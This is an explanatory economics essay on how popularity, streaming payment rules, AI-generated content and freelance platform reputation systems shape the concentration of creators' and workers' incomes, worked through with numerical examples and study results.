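Van de Rijt makes the most careful argument that the best performers win in the end, even if the results of all these experiments are correct. An inferior option keeps its lead only if each new group chooses it at least as often as the previous group did. Suppose 95% of early buyers chose the worse of two songs, but only 55% of the next group do. The third group sees a smaller majority for that song, so a smaller share of them choose it, and eventually the better song takes the lead.

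He tested this with 5,068 people, who chose between pairs of pictures, pieces of music, imaginary presidential candidates and other items. Without popularity information, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option in each of seven pairs. He then gave that option a false lead of about 93%. Roughly half of the next hundred people chose it, but support fell as its lead shrank, and the other option won all seven contests. In the tipping model, the response of those hundred people corresponds to a k below 1, well below the 2 needed for a market to tip.

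Music Lab also shows signs of this correction. Van de Rijt compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each world. In 15 of the 16 worlds, songs' popularity matched their quality more closely in the second half. In the remaining world, a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that was most popular in each of that experiment's seven other worlds.

These results are strong evidence that just seeing what others chose rarely keeps a worse option on top permanently. They are weaker evidence against Adler, because participants gained nothing by choosing the same song as other people. Van de Rijt limits his argument to cases where being unpopular does not make an option less valuable, and accepts that a worse option can stay ahead in other cases. In the tipping model at k = 3, for example, a star keeps her lead over a better rival unless more than about 60% of listeners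 would choose the rival on merit alone.

An option can also keep its lead because people don't see the alternatives. In another version of his experiment, van de Rijt showed each participant only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same one, the participant had no choice. The worse option now kept its lead in two of the seven contests. Radio playlists and shop shelves also restrict choice, though less severely, and recommendation systems may too.

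Even where the best performer wins, popularity can greatly increase her pay. Downloads in the ranked version of Music Lab were far more unequal than in the independent group, although the songs were moving towards their order of quality. Van de Rijt accepts that popularity can exaggerate differences in this way. Rankings also take time to correct, and a musician who runs out of money before listeners discover her gains nothing from the correction.

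### What keeps markets from tipping

Varied tastes are the main limit on the leader's share. At k = 3 the market settles at 93% to 7%, but doubling the strength of people's individual preferences halves k, and the market then stays evenly split. The leader's share is also smaller if some listeners ignore popularity. If a fifth of listeners do so at k = 3 and divide evenly between the two performers, the leader's share falls from 93% to 76%. If a third do so, an equal split becomes stable again.

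Network effects also depend on whom people want to share their interests with. Someone who enjoys discussing music with five friends needs those five to know the singer, and does not much care what the rest of the country listens to. Each circle of friends can then have its own favourites, and a jazz club can support a local star who is unknown outside it. This limits how far popularity concentrates on a few stars, though national media weaken the limit by giving strangers the same things to talk about.

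A fan who starts following a second singer can still discuss the first with her friends, so a newcomer does not have to persuade her to give up the singer she already follows. But her time is limited, and Adler assumes that only a few artists can be popular at once.

If buyers and sellers can easily use two marketplaces, neither has to take over the market, and each must offer better terms to keep them. This limits the power of platforms but does not make stars less dominant. A singer whose music is on every service can reach all her listeners whichever one they choose, and can keep them if one service fails. Using several platforms can therefore leave stars with more of the gain from their popularity.

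## How streaming, video and app platforms divide income

A singer can put her music on every streaming service and still earn little from it. Each service decides how listeners find her, how high she appears in its search results and playlists, and how it calculates payments from plays.

### From a play to a payment

Spotify pays about 70% of its revenue to rightsholders, according to Hypebot (2025), so about $7 of a $10 monthly subscription goes to the labels, distributors and publishers who own or represent the music. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide the rightsholders' share using what Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) calls a pro rata model. All the money goes into one pot, and an artist with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the pot. Spotify's pot for 2025 was more than $11 billion. Spotify (2026) estimates that an artist who gets 1%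 of the streams from 1% of listeners generates $1 million a year.

A service could instead divide each subscriber's $7 among the artists that subscriber plays. Take three subscribers and two artists.

| Subscriber | Plays of the star | Plays of the folk singer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ben | 240 | 60 |
| Carla | 20 | 80 |

Under the pooled rule, the pot is $21 and each of the 1,400 plays is worth 1.5 cents. The star gets $18.90 and the folk singer $2.10. Under the per-subscriber rule, the star gets all of Ana's $7, 80% of Ben's and 20% of Carla's, which comes to $14, and the folk singer gets the other $7.

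The folk singer gains from the per-subscriber rule because her fans play less music than the star's fans. If Ana played only 100 songs and Carla played 1,000, in the same proportions as before, the pooled rule would give the star $8.10 and the folk singer $12.90, while the per-subscriber rule would still give the star $14 and the folk singer $7. Switching to the per-subscriber rule therefore reduces concentration only if fans of the most popular artists listen more than other subscribers.

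The pooled rule also rewards fraud. Suppose a fourth person buys a $10 subscription and has a bot play his own tracks 1,400 times. The pot grows to $28, but each play is worth only one cent. He collects $14, and the two real artists lose $7 between them. Under the per-subscriber rule, he would get back $7 of his $10.

Spotify no longer pays for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year. In ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*, Charlie Hellman, a Spotify executive, argues that artists could not collect the money for such tracks anyway, because distributors set a minimum for withdrawals, such as $5.35 at DistroKid. The royalties that the 1,000-stream rule moved to other artists made up only 0.25% of Spotify's payments in 2024.

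Video and app platforms more often tie pay to each creator's own product. YouTube has long given creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their longer videos, so a channel earns more per view if advertisers pay more to reach its audience. App developers set their own prices, and Apple's standard commission has long been 30%, or 15% for most small developers. Charging everyone the same percentage lowers all incomes without changing the ratios between them.

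### Long tails and blockbusters

In the mid-2000s Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, predicted that digital distribution would move sales away from hits. A record shop stocks only what sells well enough to pay for its shelf space, but an online store can list everything at almost no cost. Anderson expected search and recommendations to lead people to obscure works that suited them better. He thought the combined sales of these works, the "long tail" of the sales curve, would rival those of the hits.

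Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School argued that digital distribution would favour blockbusters instead, because hits become cheaper to deliver too and many people want to hear and watch what others do. So she thinks media companies do better by spending heavily on a few likely hits than by spreading the money over many niche titles.

Both can be right, because Anderson's prediction concerns the total sales of all niche works, while each creator's income depends on the sales of her own. Suppose a shop stocks 1,000 albums that sell 1,000 copies each, and an online store adds a million niche albums that sell one copy each. Niche albums rise from none to half of all sales, but a musician with one of those albums earns only the income from a single copy.

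Streaming follows a similar pattern. Luminate, whose data underlie the Billboard charts, counted 253 million tracks and 5.1 trillion streams worldwide in 2025 in its *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026). For most popularity tiers, the report gives only the number of tracks, but that is enough to put limits on each tier's share of streams.

| Streams in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of tracks | Share of streams |
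|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 224 million | 88% | under 1% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 29 million | 11% | 11% to 31% |
| 1 million to 50 million | 541,000 | 0.2% | 49% |
| Over 50 million | 12,300 | 0.005% | 19% to 40% |

Together, tracks with fewer than a million streams each drew at least half a trillion streams, so the long tail exists. The typical track drew very few of these, since nearly half of all tracks had ten streams or fewer. About half of all listening went to tracks with between one million and 50 million streams, many of them by artists most people could not name, so the blockbusters did not take most of it. These figures are for individual tracks, and an artist with a large catalogue can draw many streams in total even if each track has a small audience.

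### What recommendations do to concentration

A chart shows everyone the same top songs, which tends to concentrate listening on them, as in the ranked version of the Music Lab experiment. A personalised system suggests what people with similar histories have played, which can spread listening more widely across the service as a whole.

Personalised recommendations can spread listening across genres while concentrating it within each one. Suppose 600 listeners prefer pop and 400 prefer jazz, and half of all listeners follow whoever tops the chart they see. If everyone sees the same chart, the leading pop star gets 500 listeners. If each group sees its own chart, she gets 300 and the leading jazz musician gets 200. The pop star's share of the whole audience falls from 50% to 30%, but half of the jazz audience now follows one jazz musician.

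Spotify presents its own playlists as a way for unknown artists to advance. Of the 13,800 artists who generated over $100,000 on the service in 2025, more than 1,600 made their first Spotify playlist appearance in Fresh Finds, its programme for emerging independent musicians. Spotify told Music Business Worldwide that artists' royalties and listenership more than double, on average, in the year after they join a Fresh Finds playlist (*80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year*, 2026).

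That doubling is weak evidence of the playlists' effect. Spotify's editors look for artists who are about to succeed, and many of those would have grown quickly without help. To measure the effect, the company would have to leave some of the editors' choices off the playlists at random and compare the two groups. Even a large effect on the chosen artists would not show that listening had become less concentrated, because their new listeners might come from other small artists rather than from stars.

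### What artists earn on Spotify

Music Business Worldwide lists how many artists exceeded each royalty threshold in 2017 and 2025. The figures cover recording and songwriting royalties before labels, distributors and publishers take their shares. Spotify does not know how much the artists keep.

| Royalties generated in the year | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
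| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
| Over $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
| Over $5 million | 50 | 230 |
| Over $10 million | 10 | 80 |

The 1,540 artists who each generated more than $1 million together accounted for at least $2.9 billion, about a quarter of everything Spotify paid out. Between $1 million and $10 million, the 2025 counts imply a Pareto exponent of about 1.3, compared with about 1.6 for American wages over the same range. A lower exponent means greater concentration, so royalties are more concentrated than wages even among the very successful.

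How well an ordinary musician does depends on who counts as a musician. About 13 million people have uploaded at least one track, and 81,100 artists, equal to 0.6% of that number, generated more than $10,000 in 2025. Spotify prefers to compare the 81,100 with the roughly 250,000 artists it regards as professional or aspiring professionals, which raises the figure to 32%. It chose 250,000 as a figure between two counts: 288,000 artists with at least ten songs and an average of 10,000 monthly listeners, and 218,000 who listed a live or virtual event. The first count selects artists partly for their success, which inflates the success rate. If the 250,000 were also the highest earners, the median artist among them would have generated about $4,700.

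Comparing the same position in the ranking in both years shows that the stars gained less than lower-ranked artists, even though the number of artists above $10 million grew eightfold while the number above $1,000 only tripled. The 2025 amounts below are estimates that assume a Pareto curve between the published levels.

| Position in the ranking | Royalties in 2017 | Royalties in 2025 | Increase |
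|---|---|---|---|
| 460th | $1 million | $2.8 million | 2.8 times |
| 4,300th | $100,000 | $340,000 | 3.4 times |
| 23,400th | $10,000 | $50,000 | 5 times |
| 91,200th | $1,000 | $8,100 | 8 times |

The two patterns are compatible because the number of artists above a given income falls proportionally faster at higher incomes. On a Pareto curve with exponent a, doubling everyone's royalties multiplies the number of artists above a fixed income by 2^a. This multiplier is about 2.8 near $5 million, where a is about 1.5, but only 1.5 near $1,000, where a is about 0.6. Fast growth in the number of multimillionaires therefore does not show that stars' incomes are growing faster than other artists'.

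Fast earnings growth at the 91,200th position also does not show that a typical musician earns more. The number of uploaders has grown too, by about a million in the latest year alone, so a musician now has to rank above more people to hold the same position.

### From recordings to concerts

Royalties are only one part of a musician's income, and the recordings that earn them can also lead to other income. Alan Krueger, whose concert data Perri used, attributed rising ticket prices to a weaker link between concerts and record sales. Concerts win fans who go on to buy records, so artists once had a reason to keep tickets cheap. That reason weakened when people began copying music for free.

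Suppose a performer can sell 100,000 tickets minus 1,000 for each dollar she charges, and extra seats cost her nothing. If each concertgoer also brings her $20 in record income, her best ticket price is $40. She sells 60,000 tickets and earns $2.4 million from them, plus $1.2 million from records. If the record income disappears, her best price is $50, and she sells 50,000 tickets for $2.5 million. Her concert income rises by 4%, but her total income falls by 31%.

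A bigger star, with $40 of record income per concertgoer, would have charged only $30. Losing that income would raise her ticket revenue by 19%. If stars had more record sales to protect, this would help explain why concert revenue became more concentrated as record sales fell. It would also mean that concert revenue alone overstates how much stars gained.

Streaming has revived the link in another form, because a service has data on where an artist's listeners live and can tell them about nearby shows. Spotify says it has led to more than $1.5 billion in ticket sales, before venues and promoters take their shares. That is much less than the nearly $70 billion it has paid in royalties since its launch, but for about 40% of touring artists, ticket sales add at least 10% to the revenue they generate through the service.

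### When anyone can make a product

Cheaper distribution let each creator reach more people. Generative AI makes the product itself cheaper to create, so more creators compete for the same people's time. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) models the effects of this added competition.

Users have A hours of attention in total. B builders make one product each, all equally good, and people's existing habits take up as much attention as z further products would. Each product therefore gets A/(B + z) hours. If an hour of attention earns a builder p, and making the product costs k, then

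profit = pA/(B + z) − k.

New builders enter as long as profit is above zero. The number of builders settles at

B = pA/k − z,

and each product gets k/p hours of attention.

Suppose there are 10,000 hours of attention worth $1 each, and z = 100. If a product costs $10 to make, 900 builders enter and each earns $10. If AI lowers the cost to $1, the number of builders rises to 9,900 and each earns $1. Average profit is zero in both cases. Doubling the available attention then attracts another 10,000 builders, and each still earns $1. Catovic uses this result to answer the suggestion that AI assistants could solve the problem by evaluating products on people's behalf.

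A builder who makes zero profit still earns as much as she would elsewhere if k includes the value of her time. In the model, each builder makes only one product. If AI lets her make ten apps in the time one used to take, each can earn a tenth as much without changing her income.

The model's stronger result is that builders duplicate one another's effort. If each builder spends $1, their combined profit is highest, at $8,100, when there are 900 of them. The next 9,000 builders spend $9,000 but raise total use only from 9,000 hours to 9,900, so most of their income would otherwise have gone to the first 900. Users may still benefit from the extra choice, and the model does not show whether there are too many products for society as a whole.

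Catovic then lets quality vary and adds cumulative advantage, with a parameter α for how strongly past popularity attracts new attention. At α = 0, popularity has no effect. For α below 1, a product that would get r times as much attention as another on quality alone ends up with r^(1/(1−α)) times as much. The table assumes that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that one extra point of quality multiplies attention by 2.7 when α = 0.

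| Pull of popularity, α | Extra attention for a product with a 10% lead on quality alone | Median product's attention, as a share of the average | Share of attention going to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 14% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 0.4% | 84% |

This calculation does not include the number of builders. Cheap production reduces the attention each product gets, but it does not by itself increase the ratio between a good product and a mediocre one. Catovic's warning that easier entry will lead to winner-take-most markets depends on a further assumption, for instance that newcomers are worse than existing builders or that people rely more on popularity when they have more choices. If builders know how good they are before they start, only the weakest entrant makes zero profit, and the best can still make a large one.

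Catovic compares the model with Apple's App Store, where the top 1% of publishers get about 70% of downloads. Among publishers that earn anything, the top 1% take about 94% of American revenue. Catovic reports that α = 0.6 reproduces the download figure, but under the paper's own formulas the top 1% would then get about 92% of downloads, and an α of about 0.47 would give them 70%. When popularity has no effect, the top 1% get only 9% of downloads in the simulation but 20% under the formulas, so the simulation overstates how much popularity contributes to the concentration.

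### More code, more apps and no more use

Software offers a direct test because AI coding tools have already made it much cheaper to write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

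Developers who had adopted the full range of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. The gains shrink at each step because people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. Among agents that work alongside the programmer, the gain in releases was about 29% for Anthropic's Claude Code and close to zero for the tools from GitHub and OpenAI.

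Demirer and colleagues then examined software released to the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026. New releases on Google's app store recovered only slightly from a long decline, and those on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate. New software did not attract more total use in its first three months in any of these markets, as measured by ratings or downloads.

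Catovic's model predicts more products and less use of each, but the version that assumes equally good products fails a closer test. Under that assumption, with 1.9 million apps already in the store, doubling the month's new apps from 50,000 to 100,000 should raise their combined share of attention from about 2.6% to 5%, mostly at the expense of older apps. Total use of the new apps should therefore nearly double, yet it stayed flat, so they must be worse than earlier ones or harder to find. The study's data cannot be used to determine which, and a year may be too short for users to find the good apps.

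It also concludes that the extra apps did not help people find software better suited to them, because a growing share of launches attracted almost nobody. Between the start and end of 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with at least ten ratings after three months fell from about 21% to 14%. A 50% increase in launches would offset that fall, and launches had at least doubled by April 2026, so the number of new apps with a modest audience has probably grown. The typical new app does worse, but some people may have found an app they could not have had before.

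### AI-generated music and books

Tracks made entirely by AI are a large share of uploads to music services but a small share of listening. The French service Deezer received almost 75,000 a day in April 2026, about 44% of its uploads, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of uploads on peak days, according to a company announcement by Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, and at that rate genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than 0.5% of all streams. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports similar figures for that service, where AI accounts for more than a third of new tracks and less than 0.5% of listening.

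The share of uploads is a poor benchmark for AI tracks' share of listening, because a new track competes with everything ever recorded. Deezer had detected 42 million AI tracks by August 2026, about a sixth of the number of tracks that Luminate counted worldwide in 2025. AI tracks attract very little listening even relative to that fraction, partly because Deezer removes them from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer also excludes streams it identifies as fraudulent from royalty payments, which protects the royalty pool from bots like the one in the earlier example.

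In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one, so hearing the difference does not explain why listeners play so little AI music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had none. AI music has therefore reached many people, but its share of plays is still tiny, and under a pooled rule other artists lose only that share.

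The book market shows that a surge in new work can benefit buyers. New e-books on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, to about 300,000 a month, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In that research, Reimers and Waldfogel find that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text and that these books were worse on average. They still estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. Demirer and colleagues looked for this long-tail benefit in apps and did not find it.

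Reimers and Waldfogel also find that AI has not displaced authors who were publishing before language models arrived. That result counts against the simplest version of Catovic's model, in which every newcomer takes readers from everyone else. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, books with substantial AI text still sold at commercial scale, though their share of sales was smaller than their share of the catalogue.

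## How freelance platforms divide work and pay

Joint consumption plays almost no part in a freelance programmer's pay. She sells hours, as a plumber does, so she can earn more only by raising her rate or working longer. A self-published novelist, by contrast, can sell any number of copies of a book without further work.

Freelance platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer.com could concentrate work on a few people. A client posts a job, freelancers from around the world bid for it, and the client then rates whoever did the work. Later clients see those ratings, which on Freelancer.com also affect the order in which bids appear. A programmer with an excellent record can therefore be the first choice of clients in many countries. DIODE's blog post *Digital labour platforms as winner-takes-all markets* calls these platforms a typical winner-take-all market, in which 20% of registered freelancers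 probably do 80% of the work, but it gives no data for that split. Since each freelancer can do only a limited number of jobs, any such concentration has to come from who finds work at all and from how much a good record adds to a freelancer's rate.

### Why proven workers earn rents

Clients often cannot tell how good a freelancer is until she has worked for somebody. New performers in MacDonald's *The Economics of Rising Stars* (1988) are also untested, and they in effect pay for their own trial by accepting less than they could earn elsewhere. Terviö's *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009) examines what happens when newcomers cannot afford to do this and cannot promise to stay with the employer who discovers them.

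Suppose a freelancer's work is worth between $0 and $1,000 per job to clients, with every value equally likely, and her first job reveals its value to everyone. She could earn $300 elsewhere in the time a job takes. If she keeps freelancing, she does eight more jobs before she retires. There are more would-be freelancers than jobs.

If newcomers cannot work for less than $300, a client who hires one pays $300 for work worth $500 on average, and gains $200. A proven freelancer has to leave the client the same $200, so one worth $1,000 can charge $800. Everyone worth more than $500 stays on the platform. If newcomers can bid as low as they like, they bid $50 for the first job, which is $250 less than they could earn elsewhere. They can expect to make up that $250 later, because a quarter of them turn out to be worth more than $750, and these earn an average of $125 above their outside pay on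 each of eight jobs. Clients now gain $450 on average from hiring a newcomer, so proven freelancers have to leave them $450 too.

| | Newcomers need at least $300 | Newcomers can bid any price |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's price | $300 | $50 |
| Value above which a proven freelancer stays | $500 | $750 |
| Share of jobs that go to newcomers | 20% | 33% |
| Average value of a job to clients | $700 | $750 |
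| Price of the best freelancer | $800 | $550 |

The best freelancer is equally good in both cases, but she earns $250 more per job when newcomers cannot pay clients to try them. The extra $250 is a rent that comes from a shortage of proven freelancers. Freelancers worth between $500 and $750 are the mediocrities of Terviö's title, who keep their jobs although clients as a group would do better to try someone new. No single client has a reason to try a newcomer, because one who turns out to be excellent will raise her price at once, and the client who took the risk gets nothing for it.

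*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* tested the theory with four decades of performance records from a labour market with superstar pay. More than a fifth of the times a firm hired an experienced worker, that worker had already proved less able than the average recent novice. Terviö's original model does not predict this, since in the example nobody worth less than $500 would find work again. The paper attributes these hires to firms short of cash, which have strong incentives to choose experience over potential.

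### What a first review is worth

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested whether lacking a track record keeps people out of work. Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers on an online marketplace and published evaluations of their work, some detailed and others coarse. Because hiring was random, any later difference between these workers and those Pallais had not hired must have come from the job or the evaluation.

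The workers Pallais hired did substantially better afterwards. According to Lukac and Grow (2020), in *Reputation systems and recruitment in online labor markets*, those with no previous experience almost tripled their income relative to the control group. More detailed evaluations also helped. This second result is better evidence for the theory, because workers with detailed evaluations had the same added experience as those with less detailed ones and differed only in what later clients could read about them. Pallais calculated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment.

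Newcomers can also get their first reviews by bidding low. In *Bidding for Reputation*, Cui (2025) tracked 2.7 million bids by more than 100,000 workers for programming jobs on Freelancer.com in the second half of 2018. New workers started with low bids and raised them more after good reviews than after bad ones. Even a bad review slightly improved a worker's chance of winning the next job, perhaps because it showed experience.

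Cui estimated what clients would pay for a good record by using exchange-rate movements, which change workers' bids but not their ability. Most workers bid in dollars, so a worker asks for more dollars when her home currency rises. Cui estimates that clients will pay wages 22 to 24 percentage points higher for a worker with five good reviews than for one with none. About half of this premium reflects higher expected quality, and the rest reflects skills learned on the job. The premium is valuable but tiny compared with the pay gaps among singers.

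Cui then simulated a market in which workers bid without considering future jobs. Compared with that market, one in which workers did consider future jobs had 52% more reviewed workers and four times as many matches. These figures depend on the model, since nobody has observed a platform where all bidders are short-sighted, but they suggest that low introductory bids let many newcomers pay for a chance to prove themselves, which the newcomers in Terviö's model could not afford.

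In the numerical example, free bidding solves the problem because a proven freelancer can charge clients the full value of her advantage over others, but on Freelancer.com she cannot. In Cui's model, a typical worker gets only 35% of the value of her first review and her future clients get the other 65%, so she gives up too little pay to get it. Employers also set minimum budgets, and nobody can bid below them. Cui finds that a 30% subsidy for hiring unreviewed workers would raise the total gains from trade by 22%. A larger subsidy would draw too many jobs away from workers already known to be good. The platform would prefer a 20% subsidy because it collects only part of the benefit through its commission, but this would still deliver 80% of the gain.

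### Do ratings concentrate work on a few people?

Ratings can produce cumulative advantage, since each job brings a review that helps the freelancer win the next one. Lukac and Grow studied this with a simulated platform, checking its assumptions against data from a real one. Their simulated employers weigh price against reputation, and the simulations vary how much else employers know about applicants. Inequality could be higher when employers knew more, although Lukac and Grow had expected ratings to create the most inequality where employers knew least.

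Better information about freelancers can make hiring more accurate and pay more unequal, plausibly because badly informed clients make different mistakes. If ten clients each misjudge five applicants in their own way, most of the five get some work, but if all ten judge accurately, they all approach the same person. Unequal earnings on a platform therefore do not by themselves show that its ratings are unfair. In practice, a freelancer with ten offers has to turn most of them down or raise her price, so some of the work goes to others.

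Stanton and Thomas's *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* provides the best evidence against a simple winner-take-all account. The paper uses records of about 170,000 hourly jobs on a large platform between January 2008 and June 2010. In an average month, 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs and only 1,100 found work. Even with 15 applicants for every hire, those who found work earned about 28% more than their time was worth. Someone whose time was worth $7 an hour would charge about $9.

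A freelancer who raises her bid earns more if she wins but is less likely to win. If a 1% higher bid reduces her chance by e%, the bid that earns her most on average is

bid = cost × e/(e − 1).

A markup of 28% corresponds to an e of about 4.6. If clients saw all applicants as interchangeable, e would be very large and the markup would disappear.

Stanton and Thomas attribute the markup partly to differences between workers. Improving a worker's characteristics by one standard deviation changed demand for her as much as a 38% change in her wage, and clients chose from the cheapest tenth of bids only slightly more often than by chance. Clients' limited attention also mattered. The average client considered only 18 applicants, usually the earliest, so many close rivals never competed directly. The same worker bid about 3.6% less as the sixtieth applicant than as one of the first ten.

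These rents were modest, about $2 per hour worked, and went to ordinary freelancers. A market can therefore turn most applicants away without giving large rewards to a few stars. But the applicants as a group gained much less than the markup suggests. If each application took five minutes, the time spent on all applications offset more than half of what the successful applicants gained.

The data come from a period when the platform did not use algorithms to recommend workers. Since then, ranking by reputation may have directed clients' limited attention towards the same people. Stanton and Thomas therefore surveyed 113 workers in 2023, and these workers reported markups of 23% to 38%. The survey supports the claim that markups persist, but it included only people who had found work at least once, and it did not measure how many applicants clients now consider.

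### Hourly rates and the amount of work

Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, estimated that platforms had 163 million freelancer profiles. About 19 million of these freelancers had found work at least once, and 5 million, or 3% of the total, had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000. Many of the others may have signed up and never applied for anything, so these figures probably exaggerate how hard it is to find work.

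*Good gigs if you get them* (Kässi and Melia, 2023) reports that Indian freelancers completed about 114,000 publicly posted projects on one leading platform in 2018 and 2019, but roughly two-thirds of the Indians who applied in either year got no projects. Those who did find work completed a median of between one and three projects a year, and 90% completed fewer than six, while the busiest accounts completed up to 238.

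These counts allow a rough test of the 80/20 claim. If a third of applicants do all the work, the top 20% of applicants are the busiest 60% of those who found any. This group would have done 60% of the projects even if everyone who found work had done the same number. It could have done at most about 90%, because everyone else who found work completed at least one project and the average was at most about four. DIODE's 80% is therefore possible, but it would be mostly because so many applicants found no work.

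A lack of reviews only partly explains why some freelancers never get a job. Kässi and Melia judge the effects in Pallais's experiment far too small to account for so many of them. A shortage of jobs is a simpler explanation, and the ratio of applicants to hires in Stanton and Thomas's data supports it.

Median hourly pay for Indian freelancers was between $7 and $13, depending on the occupation, compared with about $1.80 for a new graduate in India. Most rates were still far above the graduate's after Kässi and Melia deducted 30% for platform fees and another 30% for unpaid work. These freelancers benefit from clients in richer countries, who will pay rates that are low at home but high in India. *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026) found that foreign clients can also pay freelancers in Kenya better than local work does, but that irregular tasks and unpaid time spent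 searching for work and building a reputation make their income unsteady.

Freelancers who charge similar rates can have very different incomes because they work different amounts. A freelancer who charges $10 an hour and works five hours a week for ten weeks earns $500. One who charges the same and works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks earns $19,200, or 38 times as much. The typical Indian freelancer was much like the first, with an open project in about ten weeks of the year and two to five recorded hours a week. Those hours are probably too low, because the platform does not record time spent on fixed-price projects. Median weekly earnings were $230, while five hours at $13 an hour would bring in only $65.

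Freelancers' annual earnings mix people who cannot find enough work with people who want only a little. In Stanton and Thomas's survey, 35% of freelancers also had a job as an employee, while 41% relied on platforms for all their income. Pay gaps can also look different in annual earnings than in hourly rates. *Women (Still) Ask For Less*, a study of 48,019 American Upwork profiles, found that the median woman asked for 74% of the median man's hourly rate. In some job categories, women nevertheless earned more in total because they worked more hours.

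According to surveys that Kässi and Melia cite, between a fifth and a quarter of freelance accounts have more than one user, and some of the busiest may belong to companies. Figures for top accounts can therefore overstate what any individual earns. Sharing an account also lets a freelancer earn more than her own hours allow. If she has an excellent record, she can win more jobs than she could do herself, pay others to do them and keep the difference. Her income then depends, much as a manager's does, on how many people or projects she can direct, which is called her span of control.

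### When AI writes the application

Before AI could write applications, a newcomer without reviews could show ability by writing a good one. Suppose a letter tailored to the job raises a freelancer's expected earnings from applying by $3. An able programmer understands the job quickly and writes the letter in ten minutes, while a weak one needs forty. If both value their time at $7 an hour, the letter costs the first about $1.20 and the second about $4.70. Only the able programmer gains by writing one, so clients can rely on it as a sign of ability, even if they don't care about the writing itself. Once software can produce the letter in a click, both programmers send one, and clients can no longer use it to tell them apart.

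In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job on Freelancer.com fitted the client's description. Before language models were common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting her bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who wrote better-tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models became common, clients were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

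Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the letter-writing tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023 for members on its more expensive plans. Workers who gained access began to tailor their letters more closely, relative to those who did not, and the weakest writers improved most. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (when a client contacts a bidder privately) fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because clients could not tell which letters had been written with it. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score rose by 22%.

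That shift should help workers with long records get noticed, though it may not mean that clients consciously trust reputation more. The reputation score also sets the default order of bids, and the average job in the study attracted about 51 bids, so clients who stopped reading letters and started at the top of the list would produce the same shift. The platform's own tool may not have caused the whole change either, because the market-wide figures compare periods before and after its launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier.

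Workers with long records are not necessarily the most able. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers. They infer ability from workers' bids and the effort they put into proposals, so a record may still indicate qualities they didn't measure, such as reliability. But ratings do little to distinguish workers, because about 80% of those in Cui's earlier data were five stars out of five.

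Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which clients learn nothing from proposals. Clients hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, while average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when competition shifted to price. In this simulation, AI narrows the gap in hiring between the best workers and the rest because it hides differences in ability. It also leaves newcomers with little besides a low bid to attract a first client, which brings the market closer to the one Terviö described.

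Actual pay has not yet followed the simulation. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, bids or wages in the five months after the tool arrived, so there is no sign that established workers turned their greater visibility into higher rates. Effort may also still matter. Most workers sent the AI's draft almost unchanged, but the same worker was more likely to get a job when she spent longer editing the draft. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a rise in the chance of an offer equal to about two-thirds of the average chance. Part of that rise may be because workers took more trouble over the jobs that suited them best.

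## How much of pay inequality comes from firms and how much from stars

A freelance programmer can sell only her own hours. A programmer at a large software company writes code that reaches millions of customers, but the company owns the code and collects the money, so her pay reflects that reach only if the company shares what it earns.

A superstar firm is a highly productive firm that gains a large share of its industry's sales, often because serving extra customers costs it little or because of network effects. Its success can widen pay gaps in several ways. It may have to outbid other employers to hire fast enough, and staff who know its products can threaten to take that knowledge to a rival. It can also hire the strongest applicants and leave the others to weaker firms. Its profits go to its owners, who tend to be richer than its staff.

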